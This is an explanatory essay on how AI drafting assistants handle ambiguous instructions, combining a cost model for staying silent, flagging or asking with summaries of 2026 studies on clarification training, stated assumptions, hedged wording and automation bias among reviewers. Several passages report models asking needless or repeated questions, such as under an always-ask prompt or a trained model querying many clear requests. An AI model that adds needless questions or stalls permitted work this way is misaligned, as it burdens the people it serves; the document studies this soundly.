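$$C_{\text{flag}} = f + (1-p)\left[(1-r_1)L + r_1 k\right]$$

A question removes the risk and costs $C_{\text{ask}} = a$. The cheapest option depends on the stakes:

| $L$ | $k$ | $r_1$ | Silent | Flag | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 70.3 | 21.8 | 15 | Ask |
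| 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 15 | Flag |
| 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.46 | 1.56 | 15 | Stay silent |
| 100 | 10 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 15 | Stay silent, barely |

In the first row, even with a flag, there is a 2% chance that the reading is wrong and the reviewer misses the error. That chance accounts for 20 of the flag's 21.8, which is why asking a question is better. The last row is the same as the second except that the reviewer mostly ignores flags, so the flag is no longer worthwhile.

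Subtracting one formula from the other shows when a flag beats silence:

$$f < (1-p)(r_1 - r_0)(L - k)$$

The right-hand side is the chance of an error, times the amount the flag raises the reviewer's chance of catching it, times the saving from catching it. A flag on an error that any competent lawyer would spot anyway is therefore worth little, even if lawyers reliably read it.

With $k$ fixed at 10 and the other values as in the first table, silence is best up to a loss of 30, a flag from 30 to 660, and a question above that. The range for flags is wide because a question costs fifteen times as much as a flag. If the buyer's lawyer can settle the payment timing by clicking on one of two dates, $a$ might be 3, and asking would be better than flagging even in the second row. If the lawyer has to ring the client, who then has to ring the seller, $a$ might be 200. A flag would then be better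 even at a loss of 1,000, and the point would stay open in the draft until someone settled it.

How sure the assistant should be before staying silent also depends on the loss if its reading is wrong. At a loss of 100, silence becomes the best option once the assistant is about 98% sure. At 1,000, it has to be 99.8% sure. A single confidence or entropy cut-off for every clause in a contract will therefore be too strict for the trivial clauses or too lax for the serious ones.

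An overconfident assistant will stay silent too often. In the second row, a flag is worth 4.5 before subtracting its cost. If the assistant is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, it will estimate that value at 0.45, which is less than the flag's cost, and won't flag the ambiguity.

False alarms also reduce the saving. The first detector in the earlier example of 100 clauses raised 52 flags, of which 7 were correct. At the stakes in the second row, those 7 flags would save 31.5 in total, less than the 52 it would cost to read all the flags. If a detector found the same 7 clauses with only 16 flags, reading them would cost 16, and the saving would exceed the cost.

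### What the formulas leave out

The formulas use one value of $r_0$ for every error, but the assistant and the reviewer often read the same material, and the same thing can mislead both. If a term sheet makes a single payment look natural, the assistant is more likely to draft one and the lawyer is less likely to question it. A firm that estimated $r_0$ by planting random errors in drafts would overestimate how many of the assistant's real errors its lawyers catch. Errors can also be correlated across documents. If five hundred firms use the same assistant, all their contracts may contain the same misreading.

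Because of alert fatigue, $r_1$ also depends on how many flags the assistant raises. A flag that looks worthwhile on its own can do more harm than good by drawing attention away from a more serious one.

Someone also has to decide whose losses count. A hospital that counted only its own costs would leave out most of the harm from a doubled dose of metoprolol. A buyer's lawyer might see no loss in a misreading that delays the buyer's payments, though the seller would.

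The most serious omission is authority, because the formulas assume that a correct guess does no harm. If an assistant drafts a regulation that excludes used imports, and correctly predicts that the official would have chosen this, the official still hasn't made the decision, and only the official has the authority to make it. The assistant should therefore leave such a choice to the official even when $p$ is 0.99 and the question is burdensome. The same is true of commercial terms that only the client may agree to.

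### Wrong assumptions against needless questions

Nobody has measured all seven quantities for a drafting assistant, but researchers have measured how questions and wrong guesses trade off in simpler tasks. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, built a simulated user to study this trade-off. For each ambiguous request, they wrote down the smallest set of preferences that would leave only one interpretation. For a request about the performance of senior staff, for instance, the set consists of a measure of performance, a definition of seniority (age, role or joining date) and a cut-off.

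The simulated user can reveal only those preferences. The user points out any preference that an answer violates and states a preference if the model asks about it. The user replies "Please proceed with your best judgment" to any other question. The conversation ends when an answer fits all the preferences or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues count three signs of a dissatisfied user:

- An incorrect assumption is a preference that the user had to correct because the model guessed and didn't ask.
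- A repeated clarification is a question about something that the model had already asked or the user had already settled.
- An irrelevant clarification is a question about something the user has no preference on. It counts for less at the start of a conversation, when the model knows little. If a request has two interpretations and one preference, an irrelevant question counts half a point before the user reveals the preference and a full point afterwards.

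A conversation with none of these counts as clean. The tests used general-knowledge questions (AmbigQA), database queries (Ambrosia) and requests for charts (nvBench 2.0), 8,589 combinations of request and interpretation in all. With no instructions about ambiguity, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 behaved very similarly:

| Task | Model | Correct after any corrections | Incorrect assumptions per conversation | Clean conversations |
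|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 0.81 | 31.8% |
| General knowledge | Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.1% | 0.88 | 30.5% |
| Database queries | GPT-5.4 | 66.2% | 0.89 | 36.0% |
| Database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 0.89 | 37.6% |
| Charts | GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 1.16 | 19.9% |
| Charts | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 1.17 | 19.2% |

Both models tried to answer immediately, so they made many wrong assumptions but asked almost no needless questions. Their low rates of clean conversations look worse than they are because the researchers tested every interpretation of every request and weighted them equally. The 1,142 general-knowledge questions had 3,649 interpretations, so a model that always gave one sensible answer could match at most about 31% of them, and both models came close to that limit. In practice, some interpretations are much more common than others, so a good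 guesser would be right more often.

Dutta and colleagues then tried four approaches on GPT-5.4. In one prompt, they told it to ask about every ambiguity and assume nothing. In another, they told it to consider whether a follow-up question was needed. A third method triggered a question when the entropy of eight sampled interpretations passed 0.5. For the fourth, a prompt called DisPO, an automated tool reviewed 600 conversations, half from runs with no instructions and half from runs under the always-ask prompt, and turned the recurring mistakes into rules. The resulting prompt tells the model to put all its questions in one message, treat each answer as final, skip anything with a clear conventional default, and avoid automatically choosing the best-known reading.

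These are averages over the three tasks:

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Turns | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Ask if entropy is high | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 29% |
| Consider whether to ask | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 31% |
| DisPO | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 2.1 | 39% |
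| Always ask | 0.45 | 0.97 | 1.05 | 3.3 | 24% |

The entropy trigger made almost no difference. The always-ask prompt halved the incorrect assumptions, but it added about two needless questions per conversation and gave the lowest share of clean conversations. Under that prompt, GPT-5.4 kept splitting points into finer ones after the user had already settled them, and asked the user to confirm things it had inferred correctly.

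DisPO improved the clean rate on all three tasks, by 7.7, 8.7 and 12.1 percentage points. (The paper's abstract mentions only the smallest gain, as "up to 7.65%".) Part of the improvement may come from a hint in the DisPO prompt, which states that the requests are ambiguous. The run without instructions had no such hint. The test also contained no clear requests, so it doesn't measure how often the prompt would make a model question one.

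Dutta and colleagues call DisPO's balance Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other method tested was at least as good on all three signals and better on one. The always-ask prompt, which had the fewest incorrect assumptions, is also Pareto-optimal. Choosing between them depends on how bad an incorrect assumption is compared with a needless question. Moving from no instructions to DisPO removes 0.19 incorrect assumptions per conversation and adds about 0.17 needless questions, roughly one for one. Moving from DisPO to always asking adds nearly six needless questions for each further assumption avoided. A person who wants a chart would refuse that trade, but a clinician might accept it if the assumptions concerned doses.

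Another reason to expect different weights for errors and questions in drafting is that real reviewers miss errors. The simulated user notices and corrects every wrong assumption, so $r_0$ is effectively 1 and the loss from an error never exceeds $k$. The clean rate counts a corrected guess and a repeated question as equally bad, which is reasonable when the user catches everything but far too lenient towards guessing when the user may sign the result without noticing an error.

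### Training models to ask

Training, like instructions, can change how often a model asks. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for when to ask and how to ask. The reward for when to ask adds 0.3 points if the model asks at least once about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 if it doesn't. It also subtracts 0.3 if the model asks about a clear request, and adds nothing if the model answers a clear request directly.

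The other reward measures how useful the user's reply was. An unchanging copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the reply, and the reward is 0.3 times the difference between the logarithms:

$$0.3\left[\log P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with reply}) - \log P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without reply})\right]$$

If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the question scores about 0.33. A vague question that gets no useful reply scores close to zero, so the model can't do well just by asking more often.

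CIGAsk, a model with 7 billion parameters trained to answer questions about financial tables, asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. The same base model, when only prompted to choose whether to ask, did so on 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones. A third version, trained only to imitate example conversations, never asked, even though those conversations contained clarifying questions. CIGAsk's answers also overlapped more with the correct ones, scoring 0.80 against 0.58 for the imitation-trained version. All these scores come from conversations with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o with access to the intended question.

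Only about 16% of the questions in that collection are ambiguous. At that rate, about 60% of the trained model's questions would be about requests that were already clear. This is partly due to the timing reward. Ignoring the rewards for good answers and useful replies, a model maximizes the timing reward by asking whenever it estimates the chance of ambiguity to be above one in three. That threshold is the same whether a wrong answer costs ten pounds or ten million, so a developer training an assistant for contracts or drug orders would want to vary the rewards with the stakes.

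*CLEAT* is the method behind the agent that asked about most of the vague instructions in one test. During training, it runs the same conversation several times with the agent asking a question and several times with the agent carrying on without asking, all with the same hidden user goal, and records the difference in results. A small added model learns to predict that difference, and the agent asks the most promising question only if the predicted gain is positive.

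This approach separates questions that change the result from those that only reveal information. If the only two flights available are with the same airline, asking which airline the traveller prefers doesn't help choose between them, but asking for the latest acceptable arrival time does. When *CLEAT* replaced the predicted gain with a measure of information alone, results on two of six tasks were worse than training with no such guidance.

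With a small model, *CLEAT* had the best average on all ten tests, but its lead varied. On travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next-best method, while on telecoms support it scored 24.9% against 24.2%. In another test, where requests were missing information, it raised every necessary point in only 35% of cases.

The quantity that *CLEAT* estimates is a practical version of the value of information. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$ after a conversation $h$ as

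$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h, a, o]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

where $o$ is the user's answer and $U(y)$ is the worth of a result $y$ to the user. In words, it is the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without it. In the first row of the cost table, the best option without a question costs 21.8, so the answer is worth 21.8 and the question is worth asking at any price below that.

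### Limits on the number of questions

A simpler control is to fix how many questions the assistant asks. *Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong et al., 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, which had to write database queries from incomplete requests. Requests in the main test contained 3.6 ambiguities on average. The model got 64.9% of the queries right when told to ask two questions and 88.9% when told to ask ten.

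The extra eight questions therefore added an average of about 3 percentage points each. If a wrong query costs $L$, an average extra question is worth about $0.03L$, so at a price of 15 it is worth asking only when $L$ is above 500. The later questions are worth less than this average. Of the nine or ten questions the agent asked under the largest budget, on average 4.8 concerned a listed ambiguity, 2.9 concerned something unimportant and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer.

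When the agent could choose how many questions to ask, it asked 2.3 on average and got 74.3% right, well above its score with a quota of two. Presumably it saved its questions for the requests that needed them. This is a good reason not to give a drafting assistant the same small quota for a one-page letter and a forty-page contract.

In more than half of the conversations that produced those correct queries, the agent had left at least one ambiguity unaddressed and happened to guess right. A test that scores only the finished query would not detect these lucky guesses, and neither would a firm that judged its drafting assistant by the number of complaints.

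The agent also dropped questions it had already identified. When the researchers asked it to plan its questions first, it planned 4.1 on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident enough to write the query and skipped the rest. Their fix, PlanPool, keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation and blocks the agent from submitting anything until it has asked or deliberately deleted each one. Compared with planning alone, PlanPool raised the share of ambiguities addressed from 80.8% to 87.5% and cut wrong answers with an unaddressed ambiguity from 10.5% to 8.2%, but added about one question per request. On a second set of requests, accuracy fell slightly, from 69.8% to 67.1%.

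Lawyers already keep lists of open issues for a deal, so the mechanism would fit drafting well. The percentages may not transfer to drafting, because the researchers kept only requests that the agent could solve once it had every clarification (171 of 300 in the main test), and a simulated user answered the questions.

Pranav and colleagues tested their assistant on real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small model for recovering them by asking questions. With a patient simulated user and one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from the questions, not better guessing.

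In the preregistered study that followed, 76 people looked at photographs, wrote prompts to recreate them, and answered up to 15 questions per picture, stopping whenever they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.8 questions on average instead of 4.9 and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. The final descriptions and images were also closer to the originals.

The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, though, and people wrote longer replies, so total dialogue rose from 195 words to 267. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of $a$, since one long question can take more effort than two short ones. The participants also had the answer in front of them throughout, while a lawyer asked about instalments may have nothing to consult.

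Stopping at the right time was harder for the trained models to learn than asking good questions. When they could choose when to stop, they generally asked too few questions, and average recovery in simulation fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training on simulated users who might lose patience didn't clearly help with impatient users.

### What developers tell their models

Developers weigh the same considerations in their published rules. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, OpenAI's original Model Spec listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default behaviour. OpenAI also told models to be as helpful as possible without overstepping, and to be thorough but efficient. In a later announcement, OpenAI said models should try to understand the user's goal and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details".

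*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version of the spec adds a subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what someone wants. In the cost model, better use of context raises $p$ and makes questions less necessary. Under the spec, models should also be truthful about their uncertainty and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Both values are reasons to tell the user about a second reading even when the model is fairly sure of the first.

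The new Spec gives little help with close calls. Mowshowitz thinks it is similar in practice to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples give more than enough reason for one answer, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The payment clause is a difficult case because the more likely reading is probably right and asking about it is a nuisance.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to ask when an ambiguity is genuine, which emphasizes real doubt about the meaning. Taken alone, that condition would leave out the stakes. The assistant is 90% sure in both the first and third rows of the cost table, yet it should ask in the first and say nothing in the third.

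Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will ask when it should. OpenAI had told its models to ask when necessary since the first Spec, but GPT-5.4 still answered ambiguous requests at the first opportunity in Dutta and colleagues' tests. Much of the decision therefore falls to whoever builds the drafting tool. Newsroom America reports that, under the current Spec, developers direct their applications within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within the developers' limits. A company that sells an assistant to hospitals can tell it to ask about every missing dose form and to leave the spelling of ward names alone. OpenAI can't set that threshold for the company because it doesn't know how much harm a wrong order would do on a particular ward or how long a clinician there takes to answer a question.

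## Ways to show an ambiguity in a draft

An assistant can flag an ambiguity in different forms, such as a note above the draft or brackets inside a clause. These forms take different amounts of time to deal with and go wrong in different ways, although the cost model treated all flags alike.

| Form | What the reviewer sees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question before drafting | A question and no clause | A wait, with no draft to react to | The user can't answer, or answers and then checks the clause less carefully |
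| Stated assumption at the top | A complete draft under a short note | Little to read, more to correct if the assumption is wrong | The note stays behind when someone copies the text |
| Margin note | A complete draft with a comment beside the clause | One interruption per note | Trivial notes bury the important one |
| Bracketed alternatives | Two or more versions inside the clause | Comparing them and deleting all but one | The right version is missing, or the brackets survive to signature |
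| Blank | A marked gap | Making the choice and supplying the words | Someone signs without filling it, or fills it with a guess |
| Batched list of open points | A draft with one ranked list | One longer sitting, moving between list and text | The reviewer reads only the passages on the list |
| Hedged wording | A clause that looks finished | Almost nothing at review | The ambiguity goes into the signed document |

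For the payment clause, a stated assumption might be this note at the top of the draft:

> In clause 5, I assumed one payment, due 30 days after the last of the four deliveries. If payment for each delivery should be due 30 days after that delivery, clause 5 and the interest provisions in clause 9 need to change.

Bracketed alternatives put the choice inside the clause:

> The Buyer shall pay [one quarter of the Price 30 days after delivery of each Instalment] [the whole Price 30 days after delivery of the final Instalment].

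A blank leaves the wording to someone else:

> The Buyer shall pay the Price [PAYMENT TIMING: CLIENT TO CONFIRM].

Hedged wording avoids committing to either reading:

> The Buyer shall generally pay the Price within 30 days after the relevant delivery.

A lawyer who reads any of the first three learns that there is a choice to make. The fourth gives no sign of one.

### Questions can make people check less

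Asking a question keeps the assistant from building a draft on the wrong reading, but it can also affect how carefully the user checks the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half received a recommendation immediately, and half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. One of these was for a lock that the person could install without help, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

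People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent less time reading the recommendation (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81). They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted more of the correct ones (76%, compared with 61%). Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations they got after answering matched their preferences, while the other group's matched only by chance.

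People who answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations with an error on a topic they had been asked about, but only 43% of those with an error elsewhere. They identified the error in 23% of cases when they had been asked about the topic, compared with 37% when they had not. Similarly, a lawyer who has just settled the instalment question might miss that the new payment clause allows 60 days instead of 30, so answering the question shouldn't count as reviewing the clause.

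### Do stated assumptions make answers worse?

The deep-research experiment by Wen and colleagues seems at first to be evidence against stating assumptions in a draft. They took questions from three collections used to test research agents and had a language model remove the kinds of information that their three junior researchers had tended to leave out. One version of each question omitted its scope, such as a place, period or population. A second used generic words for precise terms, so that the name of a species became "a fungus". A third omitted any preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. A fourth omitted whichever of these the question contained. Two of the researchers checked the resulting 1,922 questions by hand.

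Three agents answered the complete and stripped questions: GPT-5.4 with search tools, and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs in the complete question. These are the averages for ResearchQA, the largest collection:

| Agent | Complete question | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | All removed |
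|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.33 |

On the other two collections, removing everything cut scores by 26–53%. But the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly where Wen and colleagues could check them. The agents were writing well-sourced answers to a different question. For example, one question asked about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

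Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' behavior into three categories: "Ask" if the agent asked the user for clarification instead of answering, "Assume" if it recognized the gap and went ahead on an explicit assumption, and "Unaware" if it answered and showed no sign of noticing the gap. Unaware was the most common category for every agent. On the ResearchQA questions with everything removed, agents were unaware in 74–93% of runs. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 18% of those runs, and the other two agents did so in about 1% or fewer. The main exception was DR Tulu on the DeepResearch Bench collection, where it stated an assumption in 51% of runs with everything removed and was unaware in 48%.

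In three of the four conditions, the Assume answers lost more quality than the Unaware ones. But this may be because agents mainly notice severe gaps, as Wen and colleagues suggest. An agent may overlook a mild omission because the intended meaning is easy to infer, and notice a severe one because it isn't.

Two of their examples fit that explanation. In a question about trapping nets, "a fungus" replaced the species name. DR Tulu openly discussed two interpretations, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. In another question, "a base" replaced sodium hydroxide and "a mineral adsorbent" replaced zeolite, but the agent still covered the original materials and its score rose. The first question had lost a species name that nobody could have guessed, and stating the assumption didn't cause that loss.

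Agents stated assumptions much more often on DeepResearch Bench than on ResearchQA, so the two categories contain different mixtures of questions. But removing everything lowered scores by only 0.17–0.20 points on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 0.40–0.51 on ResearchQA. That imbalance should have made the Assume answers look better, so it can't explain why they did worse. Differences in difficulty within each collection could still explain it. To rule those out, the same agent would have to answer each question twice, once with an instruction to state its assumption and once without. Dutta and colleagues used identical requests throughout, but they compared guessing with asking, not with stating an assumption.

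The scores in the deep-research experiment also leave out the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can correct it. A draft with one final payment is equally wrong with or without the note about clause 5, but the note gives the lawyer a chance to fix it before signing. Some of the "stated" assumptions may not have reached a reader, because the sorting used the agents' reasoning records as well as their answers.

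### Describing the choice and expressing doubt

A controlled study did measure what people do with such notes. In Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, the task was a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the model chose. The researchers showed recorded moves to 210 people and asked whether they would accept each one. Five groups saw the same moves with different information:

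| What people saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with doubt expressed on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with doubt expressed when the model's own estimate was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

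The original messages often just repeated the person's instruction, and people who saw only those messages couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. A plain description of the chosen piece helped considerably and did not make people reject correct moves more often. For a contract, this favors "one payment, due 30 days after the last delivery" over "payment terms drafted as instructed".

Adding expressions of doubt to the description helped further only when the researchers, who knew the right answers, chose where to put them. Placing them according to the model's own uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points compared with the description alone, but it also reduced acceptance of correct moves by 19. In this study, the model's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones. The participants judged recordings of a puzzle, so the exact percentages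 won't carry over to drafting, but a badly placed warning would probably do similar damage there.

Expressions of doubt had looked more promising in earlier research. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording. However, it is difficult to get a model to use such phrases at the right time. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, whatever the quality of their explanations. A note that states the two readings gives the lawyer something to check even if the assistant can't judge its own confidence.

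### Margin notes and ranked lists

Notes beside the text can point out problems that a reviewer would miss. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags important information missing from AI summaries of medical records. With the flags, the share of omissions covered during review rose from 50.4% to 79.0%. The clinicians' own detection improved by only 9.9 points, which was not statistically significant, so most of the gain came from the flags. The clinicians independently marked only about half of the flagged omissions as important. All three clinicians also co-wrote the study, so this is early evidence.

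A reviewer with many notes has to decide which to read first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of marking doubtful passages in long AI-written texts on people, events and science. One labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. The other, also called U-Lens, ranked specific doubts and gave a reason and a suggested check for each. Eighteen people used both and could check up to five items in each text.

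With U-Lens, participants finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and wasted fewer checks on correct statements (0.13 of the five checks, against 1.75). Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time instead of 62.5%, but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also wrote better handover notes about what they had checked and what remained uncertain, which would be useful to a lawyer passing a draft to a colleague.

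The list also led some participants to stop reading the unmarked text carefully. One said of an error outside the marked passages, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Since detectors miss a good share of ambiguities, a drafting assistant that supplies a list should also identify which parts of the document it didn't check. A list also helps with contracts because if six points need the client's answer, the lawyer can settle them in one call.

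### Alternatives and blanks

Showing alternatives helps only if the reader can judge between them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked 18 marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in AI data analyses. Each person saw some analyses divided into clear steps, and others that also offered two alternatives for each step. In one task, the AI was supposed to find the best price within a range but tested only a single price. Eight of the nine people who saw just the steps noticed this, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives.

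On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though these were not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu think the alternatives may have encouraged people to read more closely in general, but that many were too technical to evaluate. A lawyer can easily compare two payment clauses, but the client may find it easier to compare two lists of payment dates and amounts.

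A set of alternatives can also omit the reading the user wants. The bracketed clause above leaves out a reading the seller might argue for, that the whole price falls due 30 days after the first delivery. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained models to give several interpretations in one reply, each with its own answer. This approach outperformed the best question-based method tested, partly because many of the questions missed the point. But the models could list at most five interpretations, and the paper suggests that questions may suit very vague requests better. It recommends combining the two by offering a choice of interpretations and space for the user to write another.

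Brackets and blanks can also cause disputes if they remain in the signed document. *Contract details* (Jackson, 2016) describes a 2015 English case, *Imperial Chemical Industries v Merit Merrell Technology*, in which terms still in square brackets in the final contract became an issue. A blank can itself be ambiguous. In *Goodman v. Kelly*, a 1964 Wyoming case, the parties to a property listing had not filled in the notice period for ending it. The defendant argued that this was deliberate, because the listing would expire on a fixed date anyway. In another American case, which appears in the casebook chapter *Interpretation*, one side argued that an empty space for an intermediary's name showed that there was no agent, but the court found this "wholly unpersuasive".

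Software can find these markers easily. One *legal drafting checklist* recommends searching the document for "[" and "]" and completing or removing whatever turns up. A drafting tool could run the same search and block signature until no brackets remain. It couldn't do that for "generally" or "the relevant delivery", because these are ordinary words that a lawyer might have chosen.

### Hedged wording in the operative text

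The operative text of a document is the part that creates rights and duties or gives instructions. A note about the operative text is no longer needed once the reviewer makes a choice, and nobody outside the drafting team needs to see it. A hedge in the operative text remains after signing. "The relevant delivery" allows the same readings as the term sheet, and "generally" adds uncertainty by suggesting exceptions that nobody discussed. Negotiators sometimes keep a term vague deliberately, but here nobody decided to. The reviewer doesn't learn that there is a choice to make, so the seller, or eventually a judge, has to make it.

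Hedges in medical notes raise a further problem, because clinicians use them to record real doubt about a patient. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied systems that listen to a consultation and draft the note. They used a list of 536 hedging terms to compare 62,811 sections of AI drafts at University of California Health with the versions clinicians signed. In the sentences they rewrote, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

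The rewritten text was also longer, which weakens this as evidence that clinicians prefer caution. Hedging barely increased per hundred words, from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms. The list of hedging terms also included common words such as "or" and "if", and the main comparison left out sentences that clinicians deleted or added whole. Clinicians adjusted hedges in both directions, making 3,440 sections less certain and 2,516 more certain.

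When an assistant hedges because it didn't understand the clinician, the hedge looks like a medical judgment. Suppose it's unclear from the recording whether a patient has asthma now or only had it as a child, and the assistant writes "possible asthma". The next doctor will read this as an unconfirmed diagnosis and may order tests. A marginal note that the recording was unclear wouldn't have that effect.

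Such hedges can also spread to later documents. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, inserted a hedged diagnosis into hospital records that did not mention it, then had a second model summarize each patient's stay. The diagnosis carried over into 25% of the summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main condition, and into 16% when it doesn't. These rates fell to 10% and 8% when a different model wrote shorter insertions.

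The summaries almost always still described the diagnosis as possible, but mentioning it could still do harm. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and considered the inserted diagnosis unsupported in 14. Seven of those 14 diagnoses appeared in the summaries, and the clinician judged five of the seven likely to cause unnecessary investigation or a change in care. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the problem.

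### Leaving out one passage

If the assistant can't choose a reading and shouldn't hedge, it can leave the passage blank. This is better than refusing the whole task when the rest of the draft works under every reading. In the supply contract, the assistant can write complete clauses on quality, delivery and liability and leave the payment timing blank. The interest clause can refer to "the due date under clause 5", whatever that date turns out to be. The lawyer gets most of the draft immediately, and a nearly complete contract may also help the client see what is missing.

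Refusing the whole task makes sense when the missing choice affects nearly all of the draft. If a lawyer asks for "the Harlow contract" and the file contains one deal to buy goods from Harlow and another to distribute them, the assistant should ask which one before drafting anything. Fixing a draft with blanks wherever the two deals differ would take longer than writing the right contract from scratch.

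The assistant should also leave out a complete unit and visibly mark the gap. If it can't tell which form of metoprolol the clinician meant, it can prepare the patient's other orders and hold this one back, with a note that the form needs to be specified. If it wrote the order with the dose but no form, someone might fill in the usual one, unless the system makes that field compulsory. Dropping the order without a note would be worse, since a nurse could think the clinician had decided not to restart the drug.

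Models don't reliably hold back when they should. Poelitz and colleagues also replayed the puzzle with increasingly vague instructions. Each time the instructions became vaguer, the share of turns on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points. But when the researchers kept the instruction the same and added pieces that looked like the right one, the models made many more mistakes and still placed pieces almost as often as before. The metoprolol order resembles the second case, because the chart contains two similar entries that both fit. A hospital would therefore be safer with a fixed rule that holds back the order whenever the chart lists two forms of the same drug and the clinician hasn't specified which.

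## How human reviewers treat confident drafts and repeated warnings

Silent resolution is safe only if the reviewer notices a wrong choice, and a flag helps only if the reviewer reads it. Most experiments on either point have studied doctors, and most have tested plain mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. These are usually easier to recognize than a reasonable reading that the user didn't intend.

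Automation bias produces two kinds of error. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, defines a commission error as following incorrect AI advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error as failing to act because the AI gave no prompt. A lawyer makes a commission error if she has read the client's email asking to "pay as the goods arrive" but still approves the assistant's clause with one final payment. She makes an omission error if she overlooks a second ambiguity, in the warranty clause, because the assistant left no note there. Silent resolution exposes her to both errors at once, because the draft contains a wrong reading and no sign that the wording was ambiguous.

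### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested commission errors with written advice in a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

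The physicians given unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose set included errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages understate the harm done by each wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted loss on the other three was about 28 points. Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

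In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. The course may have helped, but it didn't prevent the problem.

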